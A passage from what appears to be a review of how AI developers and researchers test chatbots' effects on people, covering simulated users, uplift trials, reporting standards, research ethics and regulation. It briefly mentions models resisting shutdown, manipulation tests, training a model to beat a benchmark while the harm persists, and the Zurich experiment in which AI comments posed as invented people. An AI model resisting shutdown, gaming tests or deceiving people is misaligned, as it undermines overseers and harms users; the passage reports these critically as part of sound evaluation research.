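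Simulated participants can also help researchers find badly worded questions before a study with people, even if the simulated answers are inaccurate. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. One survey asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. The simulated participants' reasoning showed that the question didn't separate how much of this content people had seen from how much they could recognise.

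### From a human trial to a cheap test

Researchers can also link a harm to a model's behaviour instead of simulating the harm. They first run a trial with people to establish that the behaviour causes the harm. They then test new models for the behaviour alone, using simulated users or fixed prompts.

Suppose a trial compares a chatbot that flatters the user in 10% of its replies with one that does so in 40%. People who use the second are 6 percentage points less likely to apologise after a quarrel. In an automatic test, a new model flatters the user in 25% of its replies. If the effect is proportional to the increase in flattery, the new model's users will be 3 percentage points less likely to apologise than users of the first chatbot.

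Effects aren't always proportional. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a straight line between the extremes would have underestimated the effect of an ordinary model. The first step can also fail to find an effect, as it did for manipulative techniques on policy questions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment.

AnthroBench, an automatic test of human-like behaviours in chatbots, also included a trial with people. It randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show these behaviours either often or rarely. Participants rated the version that showed them often 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the other 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. But the trial changed all of them at once, so it can't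 show which ones matter. It also compared two extremes, whereas the four commercial models in the automatic test behaved much alike, so small differences in their scores may make no difference to users. Seeming human isn't itself a harm, so researchers would need another trial linking these behaviours to emotional dependence before they could use AnthroBench to test for it.

*CompanionSim* (2026) takes a cheaper approach by having people rate 2,240 simulated conversations with companion chatbots and some real ones. The ratings reflect how the chatbots come across to someone reading the conversations, who may react differently from someone who has confided in a chatbot.

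Researchers need to check a link again when they apply it to different users or settings, such as teenagers instead of adults or voice instead of text. The same applies when a new model shows the behaviour more strongly than any version in the trial, or in a new form. People's reactions may also change if they learn to discount flattery or come to expect it. Replacing the model that plays the user or judges the replies can shift the scores even if the system under test is the same, so researchers should first repeat some of the old tests with any new simulator or judge.

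An automatic test score is most likely to stop predicting effects on users when a developer trains a model to do well on the test. For example, a company could lower its chatbot's AnthroBench score by training it to stop saying "I feel", yet users might become just as attached to its attentive tone.

A recheck can be much smaller than the original trial if it only has to detect a large failure. To check simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of the tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, then reporting whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. To check a behavioural test, researchers can give people two versions of the newest model, one that shows the behaviour often and one that rarely does, and see whether the effect on them is still there.

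## How few such evaluations are run, and what stands in the way

Researchers can check a cheap test against people only if somebody runs studies with people, and the available counts suggest that few do.

### The counts

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and that had published results from at least one generative system. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% were capability evaluations, 9.1% human-interaction evaluations and 5.3% systemic impact evaluations.

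Even 9.1% probably overstates how much testing involves people, because the review counted evaluations rather than runs, and a benchmark is much easier to rerun than an experiment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for organising published test results, gathered 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks, or about 160 per benchmark. The medical advice trial tested three models, and adding a fourth would have meant recruiting about 300 more people.

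Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the review with a systematic search of English-language work up to 15 December 2023. They found more than 200 evaluations, and again few of them studied users. Studies of users were more common for some risks, such as loss of personal autonomy.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers reported little about topics such as bias and privacy, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. The survey shows that developers neglect even some tests that need no participants. It left out effects on people and society because these depend on how a model is deployed, so it does not show how many developers study users.

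*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives a narrower count, from an audit of research on "social world models", the parts of AI systems that predict how somebody else will respond. Of the 106 works whose evaluations Jiang and Wang could classify, nine measured how a real person responded to an action chosen by the system or the experimenters, and none of those nine involved a language model. More often, researchers checked whether the system achieved its goal (40 works) or predicted what came next in recorded data (32). Jiang and Wang warn that these figures describe their sample, not the whole field.

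### What companies test before release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI companies. One indicator is whether a company has run human uplift trials for dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The institute found no such trial reported by 3 June 2026 for any of the nine flagship models it examined.

| Company and model | Uplift trial for this model | Earlier trials |
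|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | None reported | Two for Opus 4.6, one of them with PhD-level experts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | None reported | No randomised trial mentioned since GPT-5's system card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None reported | The Active Site biology trial, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None reported | None reported |

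The institute relied on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, so it could have missed a confidential trial. Anthropic had 11 biology and chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7 for dangerous knowledge, but they were judging the model, and nobody measured what the experts could do without it.

The indicator also covers only harm that users might do to others. Google is an exception on manipulation, where the user is the one at risk. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative described new manipulation tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model testing on these evaluations, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks the company tracks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the odds that people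 changed their beliefs were at most 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as without AI. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was the same, and Google judged both models to be below its alert threshold. Anthropic instead tested Opus 4.7 on two simulated influence campaigns, and xAI used automatic tests of deception and sycophancy.

Release testing of this kind is scarce, even though there have been many experiments on persuasion, companionship and work. Most of those experiments were designed to answer general questions, such as whether flattery makes people less willing to apologise, which can be studied with any capable model. Before a release, a company has to decide whether one particular model is safe enough. The sycophancy trial that ran from January to April 2026 used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was suitable for studying flattery but of no direct help in deciding whether to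 release a model in 2026.

Habit is another obstacle. Rauh and colleagues observe that AI developers are used to automatic benchmarks and tend to assume that they can judge a system apart from its use. Studies of users also need psychologists and other social scientists, whom an engineering team may lack. Weidinger and Isaac assign most of the responsibility for human-interaction evaluation to application developers, because those developers know who the users are. This division of labour leaves a gap when a model developer treats user research as somebody else's job. The division is a weak excuse for OpenAI or Google, which build models and also run the most popular chatbots.

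### The uplift studies that researchers could discuss

Paskov and colleagues give a rare view of both published and unpublished uplift studies. Their 16 interviewees discussed 16 studies that were finished or under way in the summer of 2025. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the interviewees did not expect the other three to be published, for commercial or security reasons. All but one were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model. Six concerned biology, and seven examined how a model might help an attacker.

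The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. By the formula given earlier, a trial with 55 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to about 23%. On a questionnaire, it could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Most of the effects of chatbots on social life described earlier were smaller than that, so a trial of typical size would probably miss them.

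These 16 are only a sample. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, whom they found through published studies and by asking each interviewee for more names. Only one person from an AI company took part, so the sample probably misses much of what companies do internally.

### Money, staff and time

The Active Site biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In the post for METR, Righetti compares the total with the cost of biology benchmarks, which was $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. A benchmark is reusable, but Righetti points out that models now often beat experts on a new one within months, after which it can no longer show that a model is safe. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the laboratory and participants are in place.

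Online studies cost much less. The participants in the medical advice trial received less than £3,000 in total. Staff time and model access would add to that, but money can't be the main reason a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't run such a trial.

Righetti considers skilled staff a tighter constraint. The four people who spent more than a year on the biology trial had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit the beginners and run the laboratory. Someone also had to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models had given bad advice. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts do something new would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to score their work against.

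Timing is the hardest problem to solve with money. Companies usually release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the biology trial. A four-week study of dependence would not fit into most release schedules, even if the participants were already recruited. A single-session study of persuasion might fit, which could partly explain why manipulation is the risk that Google tests with people.

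### Access to models and data

Outside researchers have more time than companies but depend on the developer to keep a model unchanged during a study. To measure a model's worst-case effects, they also need a version without the usual safety filters, which companies have good reasons to restrict. Paskov and colleagues suggest secure research environments where approved researchers could use a fixed version of a model without the company having to release it publicly.

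Records of real use are hard to get because companies hold most of them. Access can also come with conditions, such as a company veto over publication. One interviewee said researchers could secure the right to publish by contract, but a small research group that depends on a company for its models isn't in a strong position to insist. A company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome result, and readers of the published studies would have no way of knowing.

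### What reports leave out

Even when a company describes a trial, readers may not be able to interpret it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that reports on new models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. A finding of "no significant uplift" after an afternoon's work is very different from the same finding after two months.

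McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for such reports, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. They wrote its main checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, not for trials with people, but most of it would suit both. Companies should state:

- which version of the model they tested, and which safeguards were switched on
- who the human comparison group were, how long they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to try hard
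- how uncertain the results are
- which results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it recorded this in advance
- how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

The item about what would have changed the conclusion is probably the most useful. Without it, a company can run a trial, find that its model doubles people's success rate, and then decide that doubling isn't worrying.

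Because some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to withhold them from the public if an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, sees them and adds a statement to the report. This is reasonable for a weapons study, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the methods of a study on loneliness. A company could also meet the standard in full by clearly describing a bad test, because the standard covers only reporting.

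### Studying harm without causing it

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot makes people dependent can't test this on people without their informed consent, which means telling them what they will do and what the risks are. But people who know that a study is about flattery will look out for it. Researchers usually withhold some details and explain them at the end, in a debriefing. In the manipulation experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, participants learned afterwards that the campaign groups and food supplements were fictional.

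Debriefing works best for false beliefs. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the harmful effects. Debriefing is less likely to undo an attachment, because people can still miss a chatbot after learning why it was so affectionate. Researchers studying attachment therefore need to limit the harm during the study.

One way to limit harm to participants is to set stopping rules in advance. Researchers might check participants' distress every week, withdraw anyone who passes a certain score, and end the trial if one group does much worse than the other. Both kinds of rule can distort the results. Leaving withdrawn participants out of the analysis would hide the worst outcomes, so researchers should count those participants as harmed. And if researchers compare the groups five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of stopping over a difference that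 isn't real rises to about 14%. A stricter threshold at each check lowers that chance but makes researchers slower to notice real harm.

Another way to protect participants is to make the situation less real. The medical advice trial used written cases, so nobody relied on a chatbot for help with a real brain haemorrhage. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar precaution in FRAME, a testing method in which panels of people and scripted programs work through the same stand-in scenarios. FRAME records whether people use, rely on or abandon the system, but it scores the system and does not measure individual participants. This protects them, but it means FRAME can't show whether anyone became lonelier or more dependent.

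Many studies also exclude children and people with serious mental health problems in order to protect them, though these groups may be the most at risk. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users have a recent history of depression, and the chatbot causes serious distress in 20% of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 2.9%, but a trial that excluded people with that history would measure 1%, however many participants it had. The company could then accurately say that its chatbot rarely caused distress in trials, and release it to everyone.

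Researchers can sometimes include vulnerable people by testing a protection instead of a danger. They could recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot, with their parents' permission, and randomly assign half of them to a version that flatters less or suggests breaks. If these teenagers become less distressed than the others, that is evidence that the usual version was doing harm, and nobody has been exposed to anything worse than what they had already chosen. The researchers would still have a duty to help any participant in danger, whichever version they were using. Simulated users avoid the ethical problem, but researchers have little human evidence from these groups to check them against.

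### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without asking participants for consent. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, to test whether AI could change minds in a real online debate. They told the forum's users and moderators only after they had finished. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For others, the researchers used a model to infer the age, sex and politics of the person they were answering from that person's earlier posts, and to tailor the argument to fit.

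The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, since people who know they may be arguing with a machine behave differently. They said they had read each comment before posting it, to screen out anything harmful. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, because malicious groups could do the same thing and would not announce it.

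The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people and had never agreed to be research subjects. Some users had described painful experiences to what they thought was a fellow survivor. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on the forum's users. An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plans and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators went public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

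The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable. People in paid studies give a chatbot more attention than they would give a stranger's comment, so a field experiment can answer a question that a paid study can't. But the researchers could still have sought consent by asking the moderators for permission and inviting users to join a study in which some replies, over several months, might come from AI. Volunteers would have been more suspicious than usual at first, though probably less so after a few weeks. The result would have been somewhat less realistic, but the researchers could have published it.

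The experiment also didn't need comments that falsely claimed to come from a rape survivor, because a comment can test whether AI argues well without inventing a trauma. Reading each comment beforehand doesn't address the main objection, because the deception was part of the design and a careful reader would not have flagged it as an error. The secrecy may also have weakened the evidence, since nobody could check whether the users who changed their minds were human.

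### Who asks for studies with people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has made the clearest official request for such evidence. In 2024 it launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that combines model testing, adversarial testing and field testing, in which people use an application much as they would in ordinary life. Developers take part voluntarily, so a company that doesn't want to learn how its product affects users can decline.

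The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it does not specifically require studies of users. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign it must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and their evaluations must have internal and external validity. The code mentions human uplift studies only as one example of a method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and others.

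A company can therefore follow the code without recruiting any participants. A regulator could still argue that, for some risks, only studies with human participants are valid enough. For instance, counts of manipulative phrases poorly predicted how much Gemini changed people's minds about public policy, so a company that relied on such a count would struggle to show external validity.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outsiders were involved. The laws let developers choose their own methods. A draft standard in Shanghai calls for evaluators to document automatic tests, manual review and user feedback, which is closer to consulting users than to measuring how AI affects them.

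Rules on companion chatbots address harm to users more directly, but they mostly regulate the product. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and, from 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York has similar rules on suicidal thoughts and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Neither state requires operators to find out whether these measures work. A count of referrals doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line, and it could rise because more users were in distress or because the software got better at detecting it.

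In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The order can reveal existing studies, but it doesn't require a company without any to start one.

The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed tended to give social impact reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or a regulation required it. A study of whether customers become dependent on a product is unlikely to help sell it, so legal pressure might matter more than further advice about good practice.

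### Regular trials alongside quick tests

Under Righetti's proposal, a separate team would run trials twice a year, testing several current models together, while companies kept using quick tests at each release. Companies could pay into a common fund, or government institutes could run the trials. A common fund would also make it harder for any one company to suppress a result.

When evidence is needed continuously, Righetti suggests an ongoing trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. People who join in December may be better at using AI than those who joined in June, or may differ in other ways, so comparing each new model with the previous one would mix up these differences with the effect of the model. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning each month's recruits to the new model, an older one or no AI.

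Someone also has to decide beforehand what result would lead to action. Righetti gives the example of a future biology trial that might find a larger effect, a rise of 15 percentage points. If 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, as in the first trial, a new trial of the same size would have a little under an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. Safeguards can take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

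The proposal would allow a few months of extra risk, even when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. That may be reasonable for the risk that a beginner will make a virus, if few people are likely to try. It is harder to justify for emotional dependence, since millions of people may be using the chatbot while the trial runs, and those who have become attached to it may be hurt when the company changes it. Companies could reduce this risk by first releasing a more affectionate version to a small random group of consenting adults and following them for a month or two before releasing it to anyone else.
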